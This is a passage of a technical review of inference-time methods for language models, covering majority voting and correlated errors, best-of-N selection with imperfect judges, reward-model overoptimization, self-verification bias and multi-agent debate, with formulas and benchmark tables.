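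Agreement among a model's samples can be misleading when the questions are hard for it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 samples, with 50 votes per question. Althoubi reports that the rank correlation between agreement and correctness in that study was only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed. The 48% is a rough figure because the samples came from students on a graduate course who did not record the exact model versions.

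Reasoning made agreement slightly less informative in Althoubi's data. Across the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, a randomly chosen right answer from the smaller Qwen3 had more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one 81% of the time with reasoning and 87% without. For the larger Qwen3, the figures were 83% and 89%. Agreement is still a useful signal at these levels. The gap did not appear on every benchmark.

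Larger models also seem to repeat mistakes across samples. Althoubi cites Tan and colleagues (2025), who drew fifteen samples per question and looked for errors that all fifteen shared. These errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. A method that detects errors from disagreement between samples did worse than chance on them, as one would expect when all the samples agree.

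### How much of a wrong consensus comes from the question

A wrong answer might get many votes because the question leads every copy toward it, or because the votes within a run influence one another. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They used Ding's data for three sizes of GPT-4.1, in which each run is 50 votes on one question, and selected the runs that a wrong answer won.

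They then simulated runs that vote independently. In the main simulation, each question had its own accuracy and its own mix of wrong answers, both estimated from the other runs on that question. If the simulated runs agree as much as the real ones, the question's attractive wrong answer is enough to explain the consensus.

For the full-size GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, the published figures imply that the winning wrong answer received about 87% of the votes. Its share was about 79% in the simulation, so the question's own mix of answers accounted for most of the agreement. The share fell to about 38% when the simulated wrong votes were spread evenly over the wrong options.

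Across the three sizes, the main simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Zhang and colleagues also ran five open-weight models themselves, with one fixed procedure and 32 votes per run. For those models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both benchmarks.

The unexplained part of GPT-4.1's agreement probably comes from how Ding's data were collected. Each of the 53 people who collected the data wrote their own prompts, so the input varied between runs on the same question. If one wording favors the wrong answer 12 and another favors 15, votes within each run will agree more than the average over all runs predicts. When Zhang and colleagues let the preferred wrong answers vary from run to run, their simulation produced 1.4 to 2.1 times the observed agreement on AIME, more than enough to explain the gap. It is unclear from this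 comparison whether GPT-4.1 itself also differs from the open-weight models, because their data were collected differently.

### Where the attractive wrong answers come from

All copies have the same probability of giving each answer. Researchers have suggested several reasons why a wrong answer is sometimes the most likely one, and the evidence for them varies.

Training data is the most obvious possible cause of shared mistakes. A model trained on text that repeats a mistake many times may learn to make it, and so may other models trained on the same text. The main evidence, that different models share errors, is indirect. Zhang and colleagues call their results compatible with this explanation but say that their method cannot identify where a question's attractive answer comes from.

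The wording of the options can also make a wrong answer attractive. GPQA's wrong options are designed to be plausible, and its collision index is roughly twice what guessing would give. Plausible options can't be the whole cause, though, because wrong answers also match on AIME, which isn't multiple choice. In reasoning mode, wrong answers to AIME problems matched 19% to 26% of the time, although almost any whole number below 1,000 is a possible answer.

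Evidence is mixed on whether an answer's position affects which answer the copies choose. Althoubi reports that shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of the vote from 50% to 29% in one of Ding's tests, which suggests that many samples had agreed on a letter rather than on its content. Ku shuffled the LSAT options once for each of the eight models and found no significant change in accuracy, even for two small models that scored only 57% and 63% and so had room to get worse. Position therefore seems to matter for some models and tests, but it does not explain the collisions on AIME, which has no lettered options.

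Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a reasoning model for reaching right answers, might also make copies more alike. Althoubi cites Saha and colleagues (2026), who found that it reduces the variety of ways a model continues its reasoning. They studied only solutions that reached the right answer, so their result doesn't directly concern wrong ones. Althoubi's comparison can't test this cause either, because both modes of Qwen3 use the same trained weights, so it shows only the effect of writing out the reasoning.

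At least two things could explain why reasoning itself makes copies repeat the same wrong answers. Reasoning may remove random slips, which scatter over many answers, and leave errors that follow from a mistaken idea and recur in every sample. Faulty answer keys could produce the same pattern, because copies that solve the problem correctly would all give the same "wrong" answer, and a model that reasons better would do so more consistently. Restricting the comparison to problems that both modes get wrong doesn't rule this out. Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes to Althoubi's results.

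### Varying the prompts

Operators have tried to make copies differ, and the results are some evidence of why copies make the same mistakes. If copies fail together because they have the same prompt, varying the prompt should help, but if the cause is their shared weights, using a different model should help more.

Nitarach tested prompts in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition that gives a program five hours and one graphics processor to solve 50 olympiad-level problems. Eight copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, worked on each problem, wrote and ran Python code, and voted on the answer. With the same prompt for every copy, the system averaged 39.3 correct answers over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

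Nitarach then replaced some of the prompts with others that told the copy to try small cases first, work backwards, or classify the problem before solving it. Mixtures with three, five and six replaced prompts scored 40, 40 and 38. A prompt that told all eight copies to write code first scored 41, then 38 and 34 when he repeated it. Single runs within one standard deviation of the average make a large gain from varied prompts unlikely, but they can't establish his conclusion that more diversity makes performance worse.

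He also lowered the temperature to 0.5, which makes the samples more alike and should leave more room for different prompts to help. At that setting, an equal mixture of the four prompts scored 36, while the original prompt alone scored 38.

The paper's explanation for these results does not hold. It reports 19 estimates of the correlation between copies, each for one problem, and all 19 are negative. From this it concludes that there was no correlation left to remove. If v of N copies are right, the estimator compares the share of right pairs, v(v − 1)/[N(N − 1)], with (v/N)², and then divides by (v/N)(1 − v/N). The algebra reduces to

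$$\hat\rho = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

for every problem, whatever the copies did. With eight copies it is always −0.143 and with three copies always −0.5, which are exactly the values in the paper. The calculation also excludes problems that all copies solved or all copies failed, and these contribute the most to correlation across a benchmark.

The competition's organizers found that 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b included a right answer on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, about six more than voting solved on average. Nitarach attributes the gap to right answers that lost the vote to a more common wrong one, though some of it comes from having 20 attempts instead of eight. Running more copies did not help under the time limit. With the smaller gpt-oss-20b, the score fell from an average of 31 with eight copies per problem to 26 with 32, because each copy had less time and the accuracy of a single attempt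 dropped from 61% to 52%.

Role prompts tell copies to behave as different kinds of people. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) describes three copies of Qwen2.5-14B prompted to act as a methodical solver, a skeptical verifier and a concise expert. A separate model converted their reasoning on 100 grade-school problems into vectors (lists of numbers) so that the texts could be compared. The average similarity between two copies' vectors was 0.888, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The three vectors spanned the equivalent of about 2.2 independent directions instead of three.

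That result measures how similar the texts are, not how often the three copies were wrong together. Two solutions to the same word problem mention the same people and quantities, so they will look alike even if one is wrong. The paper acknowledges that its measure partly confuses topic with reasoning, and a different conversion model gave a similarity of 0.908. Giving unusual texts more weight in the vote scored 87%, against 84% for ordinary voting, but both scored 85% in a repeat. The study is fair evidence that role prompts change the style of an answer more than its content.

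### Mixing different models

Agents that run on different models can differ in their weights as well as their prompts. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of up to 16 agents on seven benchmarks, using three small open models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They report that two diverse agents can match or exceed 16 identical ones. In their voting experiment, two agents with different models and personas averaged 67.7%, while 16 copies without personas averaged 65.3%.

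The 65.3% is an average over three teams, one for each model, whereas an operator would normally use the best of the three. The two-agent result has a more basic problem, because two voters tie whenever they disagree and the paper gives no rule for ties. If a coin toss decides them, the vote is right whenever both agents are right and half the time when only one is, so its accuracy equals the average accuracy of the two agents, however weakly their errors are correlated.

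A two-agent team can therefore beat a larger one only if its members are better individually, or if the tie-breaking rule favors the stronger member. The members do seem to have differed. On GSM8K, the paper reports 50.8% for a single agent and 86.5% for two voters without varied personas, which is more than two agents like the first could reach by voting. Personas also changed individual accuracy: in a test on logic questions, GPT-5 mini scored between 0% and 6% without them and between 35% and 55% with them. The scores without personas are so far below the 25% expected from guessing that they suggest the model failed to give answers in the required form.

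Some results on the logic questions also go against the general claim. When agents debated instead of voting, the two mixed agents with personas scored 38.9%, while sixteen copies of Mistral scored 44.4%. When four agents with personas voted, copies of Llama scored 54.0% and the mixture scored 52.4%.

Larger mixtures give better evidence that changing the model helps. With 16 voters and no personas, the mixture scored 50.0% on the logic questions, while the best single-model team scored 44.4%. Across the seven benchmarks, the best average for mixed models without personas was 71.5%, against 65.5% for the average single-model team. Part of that difference may again come from including a strong model, but on the logic questions the mixture outscored the single-model teams of all three of its members.

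Yang and colleagues also computed an effective number of agents from how similar the agents' texts were. On ARC, a set of school science questions, giving agents different personas raised this number from 1.20 to 1.35, but voting accuracy rose only 0.2 points. Using different models raised it only to 1.25, but accuracy rose 2.5 points. Differences in how agents write therefore don't reliably show whether they make different errors, and prompts that vary the wording of an answer are a poor substitute for different models.

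Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), which Zhang and colleagues cite, compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong on a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree 33% of the time. A mixed team therefore also acts like fewer independent voters than it has members, especially on questions where most models choose the same wrong answer.

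## Choosing the best of many answers with a fallible judge

Voting depends only on how many copies gave each answer. Best-of-N instead returns whichever of the N answers a judge model scores highest. The judge may be a reward model, which outputs a single number, or an ordinary language model that reads a solution and ends with a verdict.

For best-of-n to succeed, at least one copy has to produce a right answer, and the judge then has to score a right answer above every wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, write the chance of success as

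$$S_N=\sum_{k=0}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}A_N(k)$$

The binomial part is the chance that exactly k of the N answers are right, and $A_N(k)$ is the chance that the judge then picks one of those k. With a perfect judge, $A_N(k)$ is 1 whenever k is at least 1, and the sum reduces to pass@N, the chance that at least one answer is right.

### The selection gap

The selection gap is pass@N minus the accuracy of the answers that the judge picks. When Brown and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the gap was about 42 percentage points with 100 samples per problem and 57 with 10,000. They tried a vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores, and the accuracy of all three leveled off at around 100 samples. The reward model was strong for 2024, ranking near the top of a leaderboard for judging reasoning.

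*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how the gap depends on the judge's error rate. A model with about a billion weights answered each GSM8K question 32 times and got at least one answer right on 77% of the questions. The experiment then randomly flipped a fixed share of a perfect checker's verdicts.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy | Selection gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
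| Perfect checker | 77.2% | 0 |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 24 |
| Majority vote | 45.5% | 32 |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% | 49 |
| Judge that looks only at the answer's format | 21.3% | 56 |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% | 56 |
| One sample, no selection | 20.9% | 56 |

A judge that is right nine times out of ten loses almost a third of the available accuracy because wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones on hard problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a judge that accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. The operator returns a random accepted answer and fails if there is none. If $s = p\tau+(1-p)f$ is the chance that the judge accepts any given answer, the chance of success is

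$$\frac{p\tau}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right]$$

Running more copies only pushes the second factor toward 1. The first factor, the share of accepted answers that are right, does not depend on N. Acceptance by the judge multiplies the odds that an answer is right by τ/f. With τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, it multiplies them by nine, so an accepted answer is right 90% of the time if p = 0.5, 50% if p = 0.1, and 8% if p = 0.01.

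In the 100-problem example, the same judge gives these expected numbers of solved problems:

| Copies | Perfect checker | Judge with τ = 0.9, f = 0.1 | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 43.2 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 69.5 | 62.3 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 80 | 64.4 | 15.6 |

With one copy, the judge makes results worse because it rejects some right answers. Going from 10 to 100 copies adds 10.5 solved problems with the checker and 2.1 with the judge.

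### Better judges

A judge trained for the task can close most of the selection gap when answers are easy to check. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The test kept only problems with at least one right and one wrong answer among 32 samples, so every error was a failure to select an available right answer. Majority voting chose wrongly on 24.7% of problems and the trained judge on 3.1%. On GSM8K math word problems chosen in the same way, the trained judge still chose wrongly on about a quarter. Checking a Countdown answer takes only a little arithmetic, while checking a word problem requires interpreting the problem again.

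Judges can also use tools. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check a solution forward from the premises and backward from the conclusion, running Python code where that helped. All the judges they compared chose from the same candidate solutions.

| Judge | MATH-500, 32 → 128 candidates | GSM8K, 32 → 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 38.8 → 33.8% | 70.0 → 62.5% |
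| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 54.6 → 55.4% | 91.2 → 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.2 → 70.2% | 94.5 → 95.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 70.0 → 72.4% | 92.3 → 92.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to check with tools | 73.8 → 79.0% | 93.0 → 93.3% |

The tool-using judge's headline gain of 25.2 points on MATH-500 is measured against one reward model, which scored 53.8%. Its gain over the same small model without the extra training is 6.6 points. It did worse on GSM8K than a judge that scores each step of a solution. It also uses about 8,300 tokens per verdict, against 2,560 for the untrained model, so judging 128 candidates takes over a million tokens.

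At that price, the operator could instead ask the judge to solve the problem itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compares the two approaches on questions about videos. Where a vote already scored about as high as the candidates allowed, adding a judge did not help and sometimes did harm. In other cases the judge was more accurate, and cheaper, when it answered the question without reading the candidates. Judging was worthwhile only when the candidates allowed a higher score than the vote reached, and the judge came from a different model family and was clearly stronger than the model that wrote the candidates.

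### The best right answer against the best wrong one

A judge that only accepts or rejects answers limits the accuracy attainable on each problem. If the judge gives scores instead, accuracy can also fall as the number of answers, N, grows. Yano and colleagues explain when this happens.

Suppose that the judge's scores for right answers to a problem follow a normal distribution with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and its scores for wrong answers follow one with mean μw and standard deviation σw. Best-of-n returns a right answer exactly when the highest-scored right answer beats the highest-scored wrong one. Among N answers, about pN are right and (1 − p)N are wrong. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is roughly

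$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$$

The second term keeps growing with m while the mean stays fixed, so for large N the top score comes from the wider distribution. When a judge's scores vary more for wrong answers than for right ones, it can pick a wrong answer almost every time, even if it scores right answers higher on average.

The effect of the second copy depends on something else. Let r be the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. With two copies, the chance of success is $p^2+2p(1-p)r$, which exceeds p by $p(1-p)(2r-1)$. The second copy therefore helps when r is above one half, which for normal scores means μc > μw. Together, the start and the limit give four patterns:

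| Means | Standard deviations | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| μc > μw | σc ≥ σw | rises toward 100% |
| μc < μw | σc > σw | falls, then recovers toward 100% |
| μc > μw | σc < σw | rises, then falls toward 0% |
| μc < μw | σc ≤ σw | falls toward 0% |

If the two distributions are identical, the judge's choice is random and accuracy stays at p.

The third pattern is the troublesome one, because a test with a few copies makes the judge look useful. To estimate where the trend turns, Yano and colleagues set the two highest scores equal, ignoring the difference between pN and (1 − p)N:

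$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n}=\mu_w+\sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n}\quad\Rightarrow\quad n^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose the judge's scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3 for wrong ones. Then n* = exp(1/0.18), or about 259. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, n* is about 7. If it is 1.1, n* is about 5 × 10²¹, so the eventual fall in accuracy would never matter in practice.

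Yano and colleagues describe n* as the scale at which the best wrong score catches up, not as the best number of copies, although they report that the two agreed well in their simulations. The agreement is not general. Computing the accuracy numerically for p = 0.5 gives:

| Copies | σw = 1.3 (n* ≈ 259) | σw = 1.5 (n* ≈ 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 69% | 65% |
| 20 | 71% | 59% |
| 100 | 68% | 45% |
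| 1,000 | 57% | 21% |

In the first case, accuracy peaks at about 15 copies, far below n* = 259, and then declines slowly, so overshooting the peak reduces accuracy only slightly. In the second case, accuracy peaks at about 5 copies, close to n*.

Adding copies reduces failures slowly even when the judge's scores vary more for right answers than for wrong ones. With a perfect checker, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially, as $(1-p)^N$. With a fallible judge, let R = σc/σw > 1 be the ratio of the standard deviations of right and wrong answers' scores. The best right score is about $\sigma_c\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean right score, and a given wrong answer beats it with probability roughly $N^{-R^2}$. There are on the order of N wrong answers, so the chance of failure shrinks roughly as $N^{1-R^2}$, a power law. For R = 1.2, halving the failures takes nearly five times as many copies.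 If the two standard deviations are equal and only the means differ, the chance of failure shrinks more slowly than any power of N.

Yano and colleagues tested the theory by running six reward models on the stored samples from *Large Language Monkeys*, which has 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. In about 71% of cases, right answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers the wider spread, which is the rise-then-fall pattern. In 11%, wrong answers even had the higher mean. Average accuracy still kept rising as candidates were added. With the smallest reward model, it went from 32.6% with 32 candidates to 37.3% with 8,192. A wider spread for wrong answers often lowers accuracy only at an N far larger than these, as the case with σw = 1.1 shows. On the problems classed as rise-then-fall, accuracy with the same reward model fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. Because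 these problems were selected for that pattern, the drop shows how large the loss can be, not how common it is.

They also propose an early-stopping rule that fits two normal distributions to the scores collected so far, takes the one with the higher mean to be the scores of right answers, and stops once N passes the estimated n*. With the same reward model, the rule used about 28% fewer samples at the largest budget and left average accuracy unchanged. On the problems where accuracy falls as N grows, it raised accuracy from 3.7% to 7.9%, still only half the accuracy reached with 32 candidates.

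### Overoptimization before reasoning models

Researchers knew the danger of selecting too hard before anyone ran thousands of copies on math problems. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it on general instructions, where answers vary in quality rather than being right or wrong. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to imitate its preferences. They then used the smaller models as judges in best-of-n and checked how the large model scored the chosen answers.

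As N grew, the large model's score for the chosen answers rose and then fell, even though the small judges' own scores kept rising. This effect, called overoptimization, is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

To describe how hard best-of-n selects, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the chosen answers with ordinary samples. Rank all possible answers by the judge's score from 0 to 1. An ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of n has density $n u^{n-1}$ at rank u. The divergence is then

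$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

It is 0.19 for n = 2, 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Because it grows only with the logarithm of n, each tenfold increase in copies eventually adds the same amount, about 2.3. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in the large model's score closely follows

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

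where α and β depend on the judge. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve drawn through points already seen. Larger judges and judges with more training data reached higher peaks. Using a larger model to write the answers reduced the gain from selection but hardly changed the distance at which the score peaked.

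The fall happens only if the judge's errors become more common or larger among the highest-scored answers, as they do when the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right answers. Independent, normally distributed noise added to the true score would not cause it. Choosing from more answers would then partly select for lucky noise, but the expected true score would still rise.

One remedy is to rely on the judge less. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study a version of best-of-n that draws the final answer at random from the N candidates, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta\hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the judge's score. A very large β gives ordinary best-of-n, and β = 0 makes every candidate equally likely. In their theory and experiments, intermediate values of β reduced overoptimization, especially with a poor judge.

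### When the judge is another copy

The easiest judge to set up is another copy of the model that wrote the answers. It has the same weights and the same gaps in knowledge, so it may accept the mistakes that the other copies make. If it does, f is highest on the problems where p is lowest.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. They calculated how much accuracy would rise if an operator kept sampling answers until the judge accepted one, by subtracting the answering model's accuracy from the share of accepted answers that were right. The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger when they judged other models in their family, and largest when they judged models from other families. It was also larger on mathematical and logical tasks than on tasks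 that mostly test knowledge.

Better models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. The newest models gained almost nothing from judging themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from DeepSeek's distilled models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

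The comparison is not entirely fair to self-judging, because a strong model has less room to improve and its mistakes are harder for any judge to spot. The second effect also appears in *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models find faulty steps in solutions to very difficult math problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions.

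*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these effects better. Six models answered questions about medical images, and then each judged the same set of wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without labels showing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were, every judge was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A judge that accepted 30% of comparable errors from other models would accept about 50% of its own at the low end of that range and 79% at the high end. The size of the effect may differ outside medical imaging.

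Part of the explanation may be that models prefer text like their own. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that language models favor their own outputs. Using a judge from another company does not entirely remove the problem, because different models also share many wrong answers.

Running several copies of the judge on each answer has the same weakness as voting. Repeated verdicts on one answer are not independent, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out, because some wrong answers persuade the judge every time. Extra verdicts do help average out the judge's random errors. In the *AgentV-RL* experiments, best-of-n accuracy rose when each candidate got several verdicts.

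A copy acting as judge can also make results worse if the answers it rejects are then rewritten. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), most models judged their own answers correctly 60% to 80% of the time, but when they revised the answers they had rejected, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Over successive rounds, the models caught more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

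In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models trained to judge solutions became much more accurate at judging both their own solutions and those of a different model. So copies of a model can become better judges of each other's answers even though they have the same weights. But these models were poor judges to begin with, and the result doesn't show how much a large reasoning model would gain.

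### Proof checkers and test suites

A proof checker such as Lean never accepts an invalid proof, so f = 0. The formula for an accept-or-reject judge then becomes $1-(1-p\tau)^N$, which is ordinary coverage with a lower p. A checker that wrongly rejects half of the right answers, perhaps because it runs out of time, only doubles the number of attempts needed on a hard problem. A checker that accepts some wrong answers limits the success rate, however many attempts are made.

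Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement it is given. Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal math problems into Lean to make more tasks checkable, but a valid proof of a mistranslated problem proves the wrong claim. A fallible model or person has to do the translation, and the agents in Verus-SpecGym wrote a correct specification only about 57% of the time.

Test suites fall between proof checkers and judges in reliability, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often this happens in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used models of varying strength to generate at least 200 programs for each HumanEval problem, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them on the much larger test suite of HumanEval+.

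Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. Even with unlimited attempts, a model can only reach the accuracy of its passing programs, and for several weak models this was below what GPT-4o achieved with a single attempt. Much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests. The researchers assumed that any program passing the larger suite was correct, so the true limits may be lower.

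A wrong program that passes its tests can also be worse than no program, because somebody may deploy it. Suppose a right program is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −c, and no program is worth 0. Returning a passing program is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 89% for c = 8. Harder problems need more attempts, and their passing programs are more often wrong, so programs that first pass on later attempts are less likely to be right. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation was free. For weak models and a large c, it was sometimes zero.

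## Letting copies debate

Unlike a vote or a judge, a debate can reach a right answer that none of the copies gave at first, because the copies revise their answers after reading one another's. These revisions can also replace right answers with wrong ones.

### The original procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, described the version that many later studies use or test:

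1. Each copy answers the question on its own.
2. A program pastes the other copies' answers, including their reasoning, into each copy's prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. Step 2 repeats for a set number of rounds, each time with the latest answers.

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly counted 595 gems, while the other set up the wrong equation and got 225. After reading the first copy's solution, the second changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

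The copies usually end up agreeing, and a vote can settle the cases where they don't. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models a debate as T rounds of updates on a graph that records which copies can see each other's answers. With T = 0, the debate is an ordinary vote.

In the main experiments, three copies of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, debated for two rounds. The arithmetic task was to evaluate expressions with six numbers. The chess task was to suggest the next move in a game between grandmasters, and the program Stockfish scored the move.

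| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Chess score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 67.0% | 77.0% | 91.4 |
| One copy that reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% | 102.1 |
| Vote among three copies | 69.0% | 81.0% | 102.2 |
| Debate among three copies | 81.8% | 85.0% | 122.9 |

Debate clearly beat the vote on arithmetic. On GSM8K, it led by four points on 100 problems, which is within the margin of error. The comparison also favors debate, because three debaters write at least six answers and three voters write only three. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, debate scored 71.1% against 63.9% for one copy. Du and colleagues left out the vote there because they said answers in this group of tasks are hard to compare, but multiple-choice letters are not.

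Accuracy on arithmetic rose with the number of copies, and with the number of rounds up to about four. Larger debates take more compute, because each of N copies reads N − 1 answers in every round. The total is 6 answers per round for three copies and 870 for thirty. With five or more copies, Du and colleagues had a model summarize the answers before the copies read them.

They also found that the copies agreed somewhat too readily. A prompt that made them keep their own solutions longer slowed agreement but improved the final answers. In some debates, the copies agreed on a wrong answer and then confidently affirmed it.

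*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, finds that the field settled on debates in which every copy sees every other copy's full answer and a vote decides the outcome. It attributes this choice to convention rather than systematic comparison of designs.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of debate with simpler methods on seven sets of questions, mostly using GPT-3.5. One kind was Du and colleagues' procedure. In another, Multi-Persona, one copy proposes an answer, a second is prompted to disagree, and a third acts as judge. The researchers tried several settings for each method, and the table shows the median accuracy.

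| Questions | One copy | Vote | Debate (Du and colleagues) | Multi-Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 59% | 60% | 61% | 57% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 70% | 72% | 71% | 69% |
| MMLU (medical topics) | 72% | 75% | 70% | 69% |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 43% | 46% | 39% | 42% |
| CIAR (counterintuitive arithmetic) | 50% | 52% | 46% | 50% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28% | 29% | 25% | 29% |
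| Chess (tracking a game) | 18% | 21% | 25% | 29% |

The vote did better than the original debate procedure on five of the seven sets. One of the vote's published figures for GPQA must be wrong, since its best score, 24%, is below its median. The study plots accuracy against cost but does not give the methods equal budgets.

Debate also depended heavily on its settings. Smit and colleagues instructed a copy to agree with the others a given percentage of the time. In Multi-Persona, raising that percentage improved accuracy on a set of medical questions by about 15%, and at 90% agreement the method went from worst to best on MedQA, ahead of voting. However, the researchers chose the setting on a subset of the same benchmark, and 90% agreement leaves little debate. On the counterintuitive arithmetic problems, where the obvious answer is wrong, more disagreement worked better. The chosen setting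 carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model.

In *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked whether a better prompt could replace discussion between copies. They tested GPT-3.5 on 100 commonsense questions, 100 GSM8K problems and 460 logic problems, with and without a worked example in the prompt. Their own discussion method divides six copies into two groups. Each copy sees the full reasoning of its own group but only the answers of the other.

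| Method | Average accuracy, no worked example | With a worked example |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 67.4% | 75.4% |
| Debate, 3 copies | 71.7% | 73.9% |
| Debate, 6 copies | 69.4% | 72.3% |
| Two groups of 3 copies | 70.8% | 74.5% |

(The paper prints 75.63% for one copy with the example, but its three scores average 75.36%.) Debate among three copies added about four points without the example and nothing with it. The example raised a single copy's accuracy by eight points and made the prompt slightly longer. Six debaters did slightly worse than three with or without the example, though differences this small could be chance. The budgets were unequal here too, but debate had the larger one, since the single copy answered only once.

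In a broader test, *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), debate in the style of Du and colleagues beat a single copy on most datasets and models. Variants that made the copies argue against each other did worse, sometimes worse than one copy. Each single-copy baseline gave only one answer, so these results don't show whether a debate is better than a vote.

### Thirty copies and two controls

A debate gives each copy another attempt at the question and shows it the other copies' responses. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used controls to separate these effects. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people pulling on a rope each contributed less force as the group grew.

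Their main experiment used teams of 1 to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The copies answered once independently and then revised their answers twice, under one of three conditions:

- In the debate condition, each copy saw its own previous answer and short extracts from all the other copies' answers.
- In the self-correction condition, the same prompt contained the copy's own previous answer in place of the others'.
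- In the noise condition, it contained answers to other questions, of similar length.

A vote among the final answers decided the result. Every copy wrote the same number of answers in all three conditions, so this is a fairer test than the earlier ones. The tasks were 724 difficult four-option questions (MMLU-Hard), 1,017 word problems with numerical answers (GSM-Hard) and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

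The researchers also measured how varied the final answers were. If a share $p_a$ of the copies gives answer a, the effective number of answers is $2^H$, where

$$H=-\sum_a p_a\log_2 p_a$$

Thirty copies that split evenly between two answers have an effective number of 2. If 27 give one answer and three give the other, the number is about 1.4.

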